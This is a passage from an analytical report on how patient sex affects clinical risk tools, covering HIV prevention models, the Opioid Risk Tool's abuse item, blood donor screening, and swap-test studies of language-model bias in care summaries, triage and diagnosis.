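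Liu and colleagues argue that neighbourhood predictors could make the conversation easier, because a patient may feel judged if a doctor explains her risk only by her sexual history. This is reasonable, but some women may also dislike hearing that their address puts them at risk. Race was another leading predictor. When the team removed race and ethnicity, the area under the curve fell slightly for Black women, from 0.854 to 0.847, and rose for the other groups. The team kept both in the model. They have not yet tested it on patients from another health system, which matters more than usual because the model relies so much on local conditions.

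### What happened when clinics used the scores

Even a good risk score prevents infections only if someone acts on it. *Using Electronic Health Records to Improve HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis Care* (Volk, Leyden and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 121 primary care doctors at Kaiser Permanente in San Francisco. Before appointments with patients whose predicted risk was above a threshold, doctors in one group got a message suggesting that they discuss HIV prevention, while the other group worked as usual. The trial covered 5,051 appointments between June and November 2021.

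With the messages, 6.0% of patients began PrEP care (a discussion, referral or prescription) within 90 days, compared with 4.5% without them. The hazard ratio was 1.32 (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.1), so chance could explain the difference. The messages multiplied the rate by 2.59 among doctors who already looked after people with HIV, but had no detectable effect among the others (hazard ratio 0.89). Only 12 doctors treated people with HIV, six in each group, so the 2.59 figure depends on very few doctors.

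Kaiser Permanente's *Decision support trial reflects challenges of expanding HIV prevention* reports that the message gave neither the patient's risk nor the facts behind it. Volk thinks that doctors inexperienced with HIV may need to know why a particular patient is at risk, and may be less comfortable discussing sexual health, particularly with men who have sex with men. The account gives no results for women, but the trial used the model that had flagged none of the 14 infected women, so the messages probably did little for women like them.

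Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas, got a different mix of patients. Romero, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis*, studied an alert that appeared when a doctor opened a patient's record. At first it appeared only if the patient had tested positive for chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis in the previous six months. In April 2022 the hospital added a prediction model with 26 inputs, and the alert also appeared for anyone with a high score.

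| | Infection only | Infection or high score |
|---|---|---|
| Months in use | 21 | 3 |
| Patients flagged | 678 | 1,666 |
| Women among them | 421 (62%) | 836 (50%) |
| Median age | 36 | 52 |
| Patients who got PrEP | 31 | 11 |
| Women who got PrEP | 19 | 6 |
| Share of flagged women who got PrEP | 4.5% | 0.7% |

Romero and colleagues emphasise that PrEP prescriptions rose from 1.5 to 3.7 a month, and from 0.9 to 2 for women. But the alert flagged about 14 times as many women a month as before, and the share of all flagged patients whom doctors did not offer PrEP rose from 68% to 92%. The average age of those who got a prescription was 37, well below that of the flagged patients, so doctors seem to have ignored most of the older people the model added.

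The result is based on 11 prescriptions in three months. The hospital was also training its staff in sexual health, which could have increased prescribing even without a model.

Half of the flagged patients were women, although men account for about 80% of new diagnoses in Dallas County. So a model for both sexes does not have to miss women. The study does not show whether the model flagged the right women, because hardly anyone in either group went on to get an HIV diagnosis. The researchers also set a stricter kidney function limit for women, excluding them below 60 on the usual scale and men only below 30, because of the PrEP drugs that the hospital had available.

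### Women who rarely see a doctor

*Estimating Unmet Need for PrEP in France Using National Claims Data and Machine Learning* is the newest attempt to deal with the problem, and it uses separate models for each sex. Tassi, Inchboard and colleagues presented it at a conference in Glasgow in November 2026. They used insurance claims that cover 99% of the French population. They trained the models on people diagnosed with HIV between 2016 and 2023 and matched people without HIV, then applied them to a representative 2% sample. The models kept 313 predictors for men and 266 for women.

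The separate models classed 0.58% of men and 0.35% of women as high risk, or 149,825 men and 99,135 women nationally. Women therefore make up about 40% of the people flagged, and they made up one in three of France's new HIV diagnoses in 2023, according to *A cross-sectional survey to explore healthcare providers’ experiences and attitudes toward HIV*. The models at least do not leave women out, but the conference abstract gives no sensitivity or area under the curve, so nobody can yet tell whether the women flagged are the ones who will acquire HIV. Three of the ten authors work for Gilead, which sells PrEP drugs and would benefit from a high estimate of need.

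Of the high-risk men, 79.4% had taken an HIV test recently, compared with 5.8% of other men, so most of them were already known to the health service. High-risk women, by contrast, had a median of one visit to a general practitioner, compared with ten for other women. More than half had insurance for people on low incomes, compared with 11.4% of other women, and 18% lived in France's overseas territories. An alert that appears when a general practitioner opens a patient's record would seldom appear for these women.

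Claims data may also miss much of what puts women at risk in France. Nearly 80% of the women who acquire HIV there are migrants from sub-Saharan Africa, and studies estimate that between 31% and 62% of infections among such women happen after they reach Europe. Insecure housing, a lack of legal papers and sexual violence contribute, but insurance claims for blood tests or prescriptions don't record them. Tassi and colleagues suggest adding data from community organisations.

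Some projects try to reach people at risk where they already are. *A Multicomponent Strategy to Improve HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis* describes a planned trial in a Dallas jail. The researchers intend to combine jail and hospital records with what prisoners report, prompt staff to discuss PrEP, and help people find a clinic after their release.

*The Women's PrEP Project* (Scott, 2025) describes a pilot at a family planning clinic in Washington, DC, that did not use a model. The clinic trained all its staff, hired a PrEP adviser and aimed to counsel every patient. The share of patients counselled rose from 65% in the four months before the project to 76% during the four months it ran. A larger randomised trial would be needed to show whether this approach leads more women to take PrEP. HIV is nearly seven times as common among women in Washington as in the country as a whole, and an earlier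 study at the clinic found that 98.4% of its patients met the official criteria for PrEP, so a risk score would have had almost nobody to rule out.

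## What happens when sexual history counts differently for women and men?

The HIV models mostly lacked patients' sexual histories, because health records seldom contain them. Other tools rely on patients' own answers, and their developers must decide how much each answer counts. The Opioid Risk Tool, a one-minute questionnaire for people with long-term pain, includes a question about sexual abuse before adolescence. Answering yes adds 3 points to a woman's score and none to a man's.

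Opioids are strong painkillers, such as morphine and oxycodone, that can cause addiction. Webster and Webster (2005) published the tool in *Predicting Aberrant Behaviors in Opioid-Treated Patients* to help doctors judge which patients might misuse these drugs.

| Item | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Family history of alcohol abuse | 1 | 3 |
| Family history of illegal drug abuse | 2 | 3 |
| Family history of prescription drug abuse | 4 | 4 |
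| Own history of alcohol abuse | 3 | 3 |
| Own history of illegal drug abuse | 4 | 4 |
| Own history of prescription drug abuse | 5 | 5 |
| Age 16 to 45 | 1 | 1 |
| Sexual abuse before adolescence | 3 | 0 |
| Attention deficit disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia | 2 | 2 |
| Depression | 1 | 1 |

A total of 0 to 3 means low risk, 4 to 7 moderate risk and 8 or more high risk. Suppose a woman and a man are both 40 and have depression, with no personal or family history of drug or alcohol problems. Each has 2 points. If both are also survivors of childhood sexual abuse, she has 5 points and is at moderate risk, while he still has 2 and is at low risk. If both had also once had a drinking problem, she would have 8 points and be at high risk, while he would have 5 and be at moderate risk.

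The family history items can add more points for men than for women. If neither of the two had suffered abuse but both had alcoholic fathers, she would have 3 points (low) and he would have 5 (moderate). The highest possible total is 26 for both sexes, because women can get 3 points for abuse but 3 fewer than men for family history. A woman who has not suffered abuse can score at most 23.

### Where the weights came from

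Lynn and Rebecca Webster set the weights beforehand from published research and clinical experience, rather than deriving them from patient data. They then tested the finished tool on 185 new patients (108 women and 77 men) at Lynn Webster's pain clinic in Salt Lake City. For a year, staff recorded any "aberrant" behaviour, which ranged from forging a prescription to cancelling an appointment. They recorded it in one of the 18 low-risk patients, 35 of the 123 at moderate risk (28%) and 40 of the 44 at high risk (91%). The area under the curve was 0.85 for women and 0.82 for men.

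Those are very good results, but the staff who recorded the behaviour could see the scores. They may have watched high scorers more closely and so recorded more. The sample was also too small to check the weights individually. 37 women and 39 men showed any aberrant behaviour, which by the Websters' own estimate was enough to fit about four weights for each sex, not ten.

The argument for the abuse item rested on research about women. Women who were sexually abused as children later have higher rates of mental illness and drug problems. The Websters thought that post-traumatic stress disorder was the link, since it is two to three times as common in women as in men and affects 30% to 59% of women in drug treatment. They also noted that 43 of the women at the clinic (40%) and 6 of the men (8%) reported such abuse.

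This is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does not justify the 0 for men. How common an experience is in a group does not show how much it raises the risk for someone who has had it. Six men are far too few to measure that, so the 0 is a guess.

The "moderate" label also overstated the risk for women like the hypothetical one. According to the Websters, it meant that a patient was as likely to abuse opioids as not. Five was the most common score among the women, and only 4 of the 28 who scored it (14%) showed any aberrant behaviour.

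### Later tests and the revised tool

*Re-assessing the Validity of the Opioid Risk Tool* (Clark, Hurley and Adams, 2018) tested the tool on 225 new patients at a university pain centre. Scores based on the patients' own answers predicted aberrant behaviour no better than chance, and the items did not predict it in either sex. Adding information from medical records changed the scores markedly, and patients then rated high-risk were 2.5 times as likely to show aberrant behaviour as those rated low-risk. Even then, the only item associated with aberrant behaviour was a history of misusing prescription drugs.

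*Strategies to Identify Patient Risks of Prescription Opioid Addiction When Initiating Opioids* (Klimas, Gorfinkel and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on five such questionnaires and found none of them useful. In the one study of the Opioid Risk Tool that met the review's standard, a score of 8 or more had a sensitivity of 25% and a false positive rate of 17%. About a third of the patients in that study showed signs of addiction, so a high score raised the estimated chance of addiction only from 34% to about 43%. In the Websters' clinic, the same threshold had a sensitivity of 53% and a false positive rate of 4%.

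Cheatle, Compton and colleagues (2019) removed the abuse item in *Development of the Revised Opioid Risk Tool to Predict Opioid Use Disorder*. The revised tool is called the ORT-OUD, after opioid use disorder, the medical term for opioid addiction. Among 1,178 patients, they compared people who developed the disorder after starting opioids for long-term pain with people who took opioids long term and did not develop it. The odds ratio was 1.62 with the original weights and 1.65 without the abuse item, so the item added nothing beyond the other nine.

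The team then gave each of the nine remaining items one point, for women and men alike, and set the threshold for high risk at 3. The odds ratio rose to 3.09, and they call this version "notably superior". That comparison is weaker than it looks if the ratios are per point, as is usual. The new scale has a maximum of 9, while the old one without the abuse item has a maximum of 23 for women and 26 for men, so one new point equals at least two and a half old ones. An odds ratio of 1.65 per old point comes to about 3.5 over two and a half points, which is higher than 3.09.

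The revised tool had a sensitivity of 85%, a false positive rate of 15% and a positive predictive value of 76%, which together imply that about 35% of the people in the comparison had the disorder. Klimas and colleagues estimated that 2.5% of patients develop it after an opioid prescription, though results varied so much across the studies they combined that the confidence interval runs from 0.15% to 30%. At 2.5%, the positive predictive value would be about 13%, so seven of every eight high scores would be false positives.

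There is little evidence from elsewhere. In *Opioid use disorder in two samples of the Lebanese population* (Chamoun, Mouawad and colleagues, 2023), 581 adults took an Arabic version, and its scores correlated only weakly with those of another questionnaire about opioid use (0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Under the revised tool, the hypothetical woman and man both score 2, which is low risk, whether or not they were abused. If both had alcoholic fathers, both would score 3, which is high risk. The tool treats the sexes alike, but it is crude and can class a depressed 40-year-old who has never misused any substance as high risk.

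### Survivors of abuse and pain relief

The main objection to the old item is that it can lead doctors to deny survivors pain relief. Lynn Webster himself has raised this objection in two columns for Pain News Network. One of them, *Another Look at the Opioid Risk Tool*, describes women whose doctors refused them opioids after they answered yes to the abuse question. He thinks these doctors were protecting themselves from blame in case a patient became addicted. He also reports that some doctors applied the item to sexual abuse at any age.

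His evidence is anecdotal, including a caller to a talk show, and there is no count of how often this happens. But the risk is easy to see, because a doctor who is short of time can refuse a prescription more easily than monitor a patient every month. The Websters wrote in 2005 that the aim was closer monitoring, not denial of treatment. MDCalc's *Revised Opioid Risk Tool (ORT-OUD)* now carries a warning that a high score should not lead to automatic denial of pain relief. The CDC (2022) advises doctors to assess risk before prescribing, and also states that people with both pain and a substance use disorder still need pain treatment.

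In the earlier column Webster defended the item, citing research in which sexual abuse before adolescence tripled the risk of a drug use disorder. Even if that association is real, the item can still be useless, because the tool already counts much of what follows from abuse. *Childhood sexual abuse and post‐cesarean pain* reports on 4,881 American women after a caesarean birth, 260 of whom had suffered sexual abuse before adolescence. Depression and a personal or family history of substance use disorder were each more than twice as common among those 260 as among the rest. A survivor with depression gets 1 point for the depression and 3 more for the abuse, which is one of its likely causes. Cheatle's results suggest that the abuse item meets the condition that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set for leaving out a predictor.

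Webster came to agree, writing in the later column that there is no reason to keep the question and that the revised tool should replace his own.

### The old version in 2026

The old version was still in circulation in 2026. NIDA, the American government's institute for research on drug abuse, hosts the revised tool, but the 2005 scoring remained in Humana's *Opioid Risk Tool*, a sheet that the American insurer supplies to doctors, and in a teaching sheet from UMass Medical School. NovoPsych, which sells questionnaires to psychologists, also offered the original. Vera Health's online calculator, *Opioid Risk Assessment Tool For Females*, added the 3 points for abuse.

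The oddest case is an R function with the name of the new tool, *Revised Opioid Risk Tool (ORT-OUD)*. It cites the paper by Cheatle and colleagues but uses the 2005 weights, which give women 3 points for abuse. An analyst who trusted the name would bring back the old item.

This shows that the old version is easy to find, but not how many doctors use it. Researchers have continued to use it. In *Predictive variables of prescription opioid misuse in patients with chronic noncancer pain*, Ramírez-Maestre, López-Martínez and Esteve (2021) planned to use the original ten items in a study of Spanish patients, as a benchmark for a better questionnaire.

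### The same questions for every blood donor

Blood services changed their rules in the opposite direction, from rules based on a group to rules based on behaviour. HIV is much more common among men who have sex with men than among other men, and in the 1980s many countries barred them for life from giving blood. By 2020 Britain and the United States had both shortened the exclusion to three months after a man last had sex with a man. Under that rule, a man who had lived with one faithful male partner for ten years could not give blood unless the couple gave up sex for three months, but a man with three new girlfriends could.

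In June 2021 the blood services in England, Scotland and Wales began to ask every donor about the previous three months. Donors who have had a new partner or more than one partner, and have had anal sex with any of them, must wait three months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, recommended very similar questions in May 2023. For four invented donors who meet all the other rules, the change looks like this:

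| Donor | Could give blood under the three-month exclusion | Can give blood now |
|---|---|---|
| Man with one male partner for ten years | No | Yes |
| Man who had anal sex with a new male partner last month | No | No |
| Woman who had anal sex with a new male partner last month | Yes | No |
| Woman who had only vaginal sex with a new male partner last month | Yes | Yes |

Blood services test every donation for HIV, but the test can miss the virus for roughly the first week or two after infection. Donor screening questions therefore only need to identify people who may have been infected very recently. Anal sex carries a much higher risk per act than vaginal sex, and a new partner is more likely to be the source of a new infection than a long-standing one. These behaviours directly affect a donor's risk of recent infection, whereas being a gay man is linked to that risk only on average.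 Donors who have recently taken PrEP must also wait, because the medicine can delay a positive test.

The evidence on safety is reassuring but not conclusive. When the United States replaced its lifetime ban with a 12-month one in 2015, monitoring of first-time donors found no significant rise in HIV. Early monitoring in Britain after 2021 did not show a rise either. However, infected donors are so rare that a small change would be hard to detect. In a hypothetical country that normally finds ten infected donors a year, chance alone would produce 15 or more about one year in twelve, so a real 50% increase could be mistaken for chance variation.

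Because anal sex is more common among gay men, the new rule still turns away a larger share of them than of other donors. Some heterosexual donors at risk pass, such as a woman whose new partner has HIV without knowing it. But two donors who give the same answers now get the same decision, which was not true before.

### What people say, and whom anyone asks

Questions about behaviour work only if people answer them truthfully, and the consequences of an answer affect what they say. A woman who has heard that survivors of abuse are refused opioids has a good reason to tick "no". A man has no such reason under the old tool, but shame may lead him to tick "no" too.

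In a closed population with equal numbers of women and men, the average number of opposite-sex partners has to be the same for both, because each new couple adds one partner to each side's total. In surveys, however, men nearly always report more. Some of the gap arises because surveys miss sex workers and some men round up, but part of it is probably because women leave partners out and men add them. A model that gives a report of five partners the same weight for women and men may therefore be treating different behaviour as equal.

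The wording of a question matters too. In *Evaluating the Risk of Prescription Opioid Misuse among Adult Emergency Department Patients*, Young, Jean and colleagues (2022) classed 43% of 300 American patients as high-risk on the Opioid Risk Tool, compared with 24% at the Websters' pain clinic. They asked about binge drinking at any time in the patient's life and counted 58% of patients as having abused alcohol, compared with 21% at the clinic. The patients may also have differed, but such a broad question will include many people who have never had a drinking problem.

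Jotform's *Opioid Risk Tool (ORT)*, an online form that clinics can copy, shows the question about sexual abuse only to women. A clinic that used it for ten years would have no record of male survivors, and a developer who read the blanks as "no" would conclude there were none. The data could not be used to test whether abuse matters for men, so the score of 0 that the Websters guessed for men would stay.

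Treating a blank answer as "no" can make a model underestimate a woman's risk. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 women have had a new partner recently. Ten of them have an infection, as do 9 of the other 900. Doctors ask only 30 of the 100 about partners, and 3 of those 30 are infected. The record then has 30 women marked "yes", of whom 10% are infected, and 970 marked "no" or left blank, of whom 16 (1.6%) are infected. A model trained on this record will estimate a 1.6% risk for the 70 women with new partners who were not asked, although their true risk is 10%. If doctors ask every man, the estimate for a man with the same history will be correct.

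A developer can reduce the damage by recording "not asked" as a separate answer. But doctors tend to ask the patients they already suspect are at risk, so the model may then use whether a patient was asked to predict risk, and the prediction would depend partly on the doctor's impression of the patient. Asking everybody is better, and blood services can do this because every donor fills in the same form.

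### When behaviour is the better predictor

The blood donor questions are better than the rule they replaced because they cover recent acts that can transmit the virus, everyone answers the same questions, and the same answers lead to the same decision. Answering honestly also has only a minor consequence for donors, usually a three-month wait. Pain clinic patients can lose their treatment by answering honestly, so the same kind of question will get less reliable answers there.

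The abuse item fails on nearly all of these points. It concerns something another person did to the patient, often decades earlier, and the abuse affects opioid use through depression and drug problems, which the doctor can ask about directly. Scoring the item only for women applied a finding about some women to all female survivors. The item looks more individual than a point for being female, but it still depends on the patient's sex.

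Different weights for women and men can be right, and probably are in the liver score. A developer who wants to use them should publish the estimate for each sex and the number of people it is based on. For sexual abuse in the Opioid Risk Tool, the men's estimate would have been based on six patients.

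## What do language models do when only the patient's sex changes?

Anyone can look up the Opioid Risk Tool's points for women and men, but a large language model has no table of points to check. To find out how a patient's sex affects its answers, researchers run a swap test, in which they change only the sex and compare the results.

Suppose a doctor types "a 70-year-old man has had chest pain for an hour" into a model, then types the same sentence with "woman" instead of "man". If the answers differ consistently, the changed word must be the cause, because nothing else changed. The effect of sex is harder to isolate in hospital records, because the women and men in them also differ in age, illness and other ways.

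Testers need to look for consistent differences because most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If a model recommends hospital for a certain patient in half of its answers, whatever the patient's sex, then asking once about a man and once about a woman will give different answers half the time. A tester therefore has to repeat each question many times, or use many cases and check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

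A swap test, which changes only the patient's stated sex, cannot show which answer is right. If a model recommends hospital for 70% of men and 50% of women with the same complaint, the correct figure could be 100% for both or 50% for both. Sometimes the answers should differ, as when a doctor asks which cancer screening a patient needs. The test also misses any differences in how men and women describe an illness, so a model could handle women's descriptions badly and still pass.

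### Summaries of care notes in London

In England, councils arrange home care for people who need it, and social workers keep long notes on each person. Some councils now use language models to summarise these notes. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics (LSE) ran a swap test on real records of older people's care to check whether the summaries depend on the person's sex.

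He started with social workers' descriptions, written between 2010 and 2020, of the needs of 617 older people in one London borough (average age 82.5). He used Meta's Llama 3 model to write a second version of each description with the sex reversed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched. He also left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or a sex-specific matter such as a mastectomy, because reversing the sex would have changed the case.

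Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Llama 3 and Google's Gemma were from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5 were from 2019. The models produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives the number of pairs as 29,616.) Rickman counted how often the summaries used words from lists he had drawn up for each theme.

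| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more words about physical health for men than for women, and 8% more about mental health. Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any of Rickman's measures. The older models fell in between. BART, for example, used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 times for men.

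The gaps were wider for some individual words. In 3,702 summaries for each sex, Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, "complex" 167 times compared with 105, and "disabled" 18 times compared with once. These words were uncommon, with "complex" appearing about 45 times per 1,000 summaries of men and 28 times per 1,000 of women.

In one example, Gemma was given notes about an 84-year-old living alone that differed only in the patient's sex. It wrote that the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". For the woman it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." A manager deciding whom to visit first would probably pick the man.

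Gemma also tended to begin a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") and a man's by describing him. The word "text" appeared 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. Such openings take up space when a summary has a length limit, which may be one reason the summaries included fewer of the women's health problems.

The summaries for both versions can be checked against the same notes. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a term was not in the original notes. So Gemma left illnesses that were in the notes out of the women's summaries, rather than making up extra illnesses for the men.

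The overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Rickman (2025) repeated the analysis on about 400 invented case notes, which he made so that others could check it without seeing private records. Gemma again mentioned health problems more for men, and Llama 3 again showed no difference. Two programs that measure how positive or negative a text sounds both rated Gemma's summaries of women as slightly more positive. However, the programs' scores were barely correlated (0.09), so the word counts are better evidence.

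The study tested summaries, and no social worker made a decision from them, so it does not show that any woman got less care. Rickman expects that meeting the person would correct some false impressions, but not all. The notes were also short, at most 500 words, and came from one borough. LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but it is not clear which models.

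Google said it would examine the findings. According to Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says*, the company pointed out that the study had used the first generation of Gemma, when the third was already out. Inside Telecom's *AI Tools Expose Hidden Gender Bias in Women’s Healthcare* adds that Google had never intended Gemma for medical or care use. The first point is fair because the result may not hold for later versions, but it isn't evidence that they are better. Anyone can download Gemma and run it on their own computers, so an old version can stay in use for years. The second point would matter more if councils said which models they use.

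Llama 3 and Gemma were released in the same year, are similar in size and summarised the same notes, but only Gemma treated women and men differently. Both results are equally useful to a council, which could run the same test before it buys a model.

### The same headache at 25, 38 and 65

A summary affects a decision indirectly, but some programs tell patients where to go for help. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (triage means sorting patients by urgency), Wong (2026) tested three of the cheaper, faster models that companies are likely to build into such programs.

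Every prompt described the same symptoms: two weeks of constant headache that painkillers did not help, blurred vision, morning nausea and spots before the eyes. Only the last sentence changed, for example to "I'm a 25-year-old woman and this has never happened to me before." The seven versions covered a man and a woman at 25, 38 and 65, and a 38-year-old of unstated sex. Each model answered each version 30 times, for a total of 630 trials. It had to give a diagnosis, a severity from 1 to 10 and one of three actions: emergency room, doctor's appointment or self-care.

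| Share sent to the emergency room | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Sex not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

Claude sent 29 of 30 men aged 25 to the emergency room, but only 2 of 30 women of the same age. All three models sent significantly fewer women than men at that age. Among 38-year-olds, only Gemini still had a clear gap (GPT's could be chance), and among 65-year-olds there was no gap. The severity scores hardly varied, with averages between 7 and 9 for all groups.

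Wong attributes the difference to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a build-up of pressure around the brain with no known cause. It is five to nine times as common in women as in men, and it mostly affects women of childbearing age. Gemini gave this diagnosis to all the women aged 25 and 38, 77% of the men aged 25, 27% of the men aged 38, and nobody aged 65. Doctors usually manage the disease with outpatient appointments, but a possible brain tumour, which can cause the same symptoms, is a reason to go to hospital at once. Wong calls the pattern diagnostic substitution, because the patient's sex changes the diagnosis, which then changes the urgency.

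The format of the answer may have contributed to this. A language model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on those before it. The prompt listed the diagnosis before the action, so the model had probably already named a disease that doctors treat in outpatient clinics when it came to the action.

The ages fit this explanation well, but other results fit it less well. Claude gave the same diagnosis to 87% of the women of 38 and still sent all of them to the emergency room. Gemini also mentioned a possible tumour or other mass in 87% of its answers for the young women, compared with 97% for the men of 25, yet it never sent the women to the emergency room. A better test would ask for the urgency without asking for a diagnosis, or give the model the diagnosis and change only the patient's sex. Wong recommends that developers separate urgency from diagnosis but did not test whether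 this closes the gap.

A young woman with these symptoms is more likely to have the disease than a young man, so the models were right about the diagnosis, and a doctor would be wrong to ignore the difference. Wong accepts this but argues that it doesn't affect urgency. The disease can permanently damage the optic nerve if untreated, so the symptoms call for prompt investigation whether the cause is raised pressure or a tumour.

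The disagreement depends on whether the likely disease needs same-day attention. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tumour is the cause for 5% of such women and 15% of such men. If only a tumour needed attention the same day, it could make sense to treat men as more urgent, though a 5% chance of a brain tumour would still worry most doctors. If both diseases need it, the percentages make no difference. Wong's reply is persuasive on this point, but the study did not ask any doctors what they would do, so it does not show whether 7% or 97% is closer to good practice. Many of the answers that sent women to a doctor's appointment also called for "urgent evaluation", which the three-way choice of action hid.

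The experiment also uses only one case description. Thirty repeats measure quite precisely how a model responds to that text, but not how it would respond to chest pain or a broken wrist. Wong chose symptoms for which a disease found mostly in women is a strong candidate, so the gap is probably much larger here than for most complaints.

### Thousands of emergency cases

A test with many more cases found much smaller effects. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) rewrote 9,346 records from the emergency department of a Boston hospital as short descriptions giving the patient's age, complaint, vital signs, history and medicines. Because the records had no names, the researchers added an invented first name to each. They made a second version of each description with the sex and name changed, and asked five models to choose a level on the scale that American nurses use, from 1 (needs resuscitation)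 to 5 (not urgent).

The first column of figures below is the share of pairs in which the two versions got different levels. The next two are calculated from the ratio Young and Matthews report between changes against women and changes against men. The last is the share of pairs that differed when Young and Matthews removed the name, sex and age from both versions.

| Model | Levels differed | Woman's less urgent | Man's less urgent | Differed after removal |
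|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to count anything over 5% in the first column as more than chance, and all five models exceeded that. The last column casts doubt on this threshold. With the name, sex and age removed, the two versions of a case should be the same text, yet Nemotron gave them different levels 63.5% of the time. Its answers are unstable even at a temperature of zero, where there should be little randomness. Mistral and DeepSeek seem to be unstable too, to a lesser degree.

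DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level about twice as often as the man, and this imbalance disappeared when the researchers removed names, sexes and ages. Overall, it rated women less urgent in about 4 more cases per 100 than men. Gemini's net difference was under 2 in 100. But only 0.4% of its answers changed when the researchers ran 500 identical cases twice, so the patient's name and sex caused nearly all of the 11.7% that changed between the man and the woman. Some women were rated more urgent and others less, so a hospital that compared only the averages for women and men would miss most of these changes.

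The effects of name and sex differed between the two models. When the researchers changed only the sex and kept the name, DeepSeek still favoured men (a ratio of 1.57), while Gemini's changes balanced out exactly between men and women.

The researchers also tried three ways of reducing the problem. Telling the models to ignore demographics cut Gemini's imbalance but barely changed DeepSeek's, and it made Mistral and GPT-4.1-Nano much less consistent. When asked to reason step by step, all five models agreed less with the nurses who had seen the patients. Removing the name, sex and age worked best for Gemini, which then agreed with the nurses only slightly less. DeepSeek's agreement fell more, probably because age is a real clue to how ill somebody is.

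Removing the name and sex but keeping the age left DeepSeek with a ratio of 1.25 against women. Young and Matthews attribute this to age, but both versions of a case have the same age, which suggests that some other difference between the two sets of runs caused it.

These are written cases, whereas a triage nurse also observes how a patient walks, breathes and speaks. The best of the five models chose the same level as the nurse in only 44% of cases, so none was close to replacing a nurse. The nurse's level is not necessarily right, though.

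Young and Matthews describe a similar study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, who used more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital. Identical patients got a less urgent score about 2.1% more often when the text presented them as women, which is close to the figures for Gemini and DeepSeek. Wong's result is compatible with these figures, because the average effect over thousands of complaints can be small even if the effect is very large for a few.

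### Diagnoses and guesses

A patient's sex can also change which diseases a model suggests. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases in which, under current guidelines, sex should not affect the first steps of diagnosis. They gave male and female versions of each case to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses ten times for each version, and the team merged the ten lists into one.

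At a medium temperature, at least one of the five diagnoses differed between the sexes in 58% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek, 66% for Claude and 78% for ChatGPT. The team measured the overlap between the male and female lists by dividing the number of diagnoses on both lists by the number on either. Two lists of five that share four contain six different diagnoses, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. The models averaged between 0.66 and 0.78, so the two lists typically differed by one diagnosis or none.

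Some of this difference is probably random. The overlap fell as the team raised the temperature, from 0.76 to 0.50 for ChatGPT, and sex cannot explain that. The team does not report comparing two female lists from separate runs, which would have shown how much lists differ when the patient's sex stays the same. The study is therefore weaker evidence of an effect of sex than the percentages suggest.

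In the study's other experiment, the team removed all mention of sex from the cases and made the models say whether the patient was male or female. ChatGPT answered "female" 70% of the time and Gemini only 36%. All four models called the psychiatry, rheumatology and haematology patients female every time, and the cardiology and urology patients male every time. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had just one case, and these results show how consistently the models answered a given case more than how they treat a whole specialty. When the team allowed the models to decline, ChatGPT always did and DeepSeek did so 58% of the time, which suggests that requiring an answer can produce one even when the case gives no basis for it.

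A related test changed the doctor's sex instead of the patient's. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, told six models to act as a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unstated sex, and gave them 117 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They tested for what they called assignment consistency, meaning that a model's answer should not depend on the role it is assigned.

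The models' diagnoses were mostly stable. In more than 90% of cases, a model was right in all three roles or wrong in all three, though this counts three different wrong answers as consistent. Their answers were less stable on whether the patient's sex was relevant to the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in all three roles in over 90% of cases, but Llama 3.1 did so in only 59%. Llama called the patient's sex relevant more often in the role of a male doctor than in the role of a female doctor.

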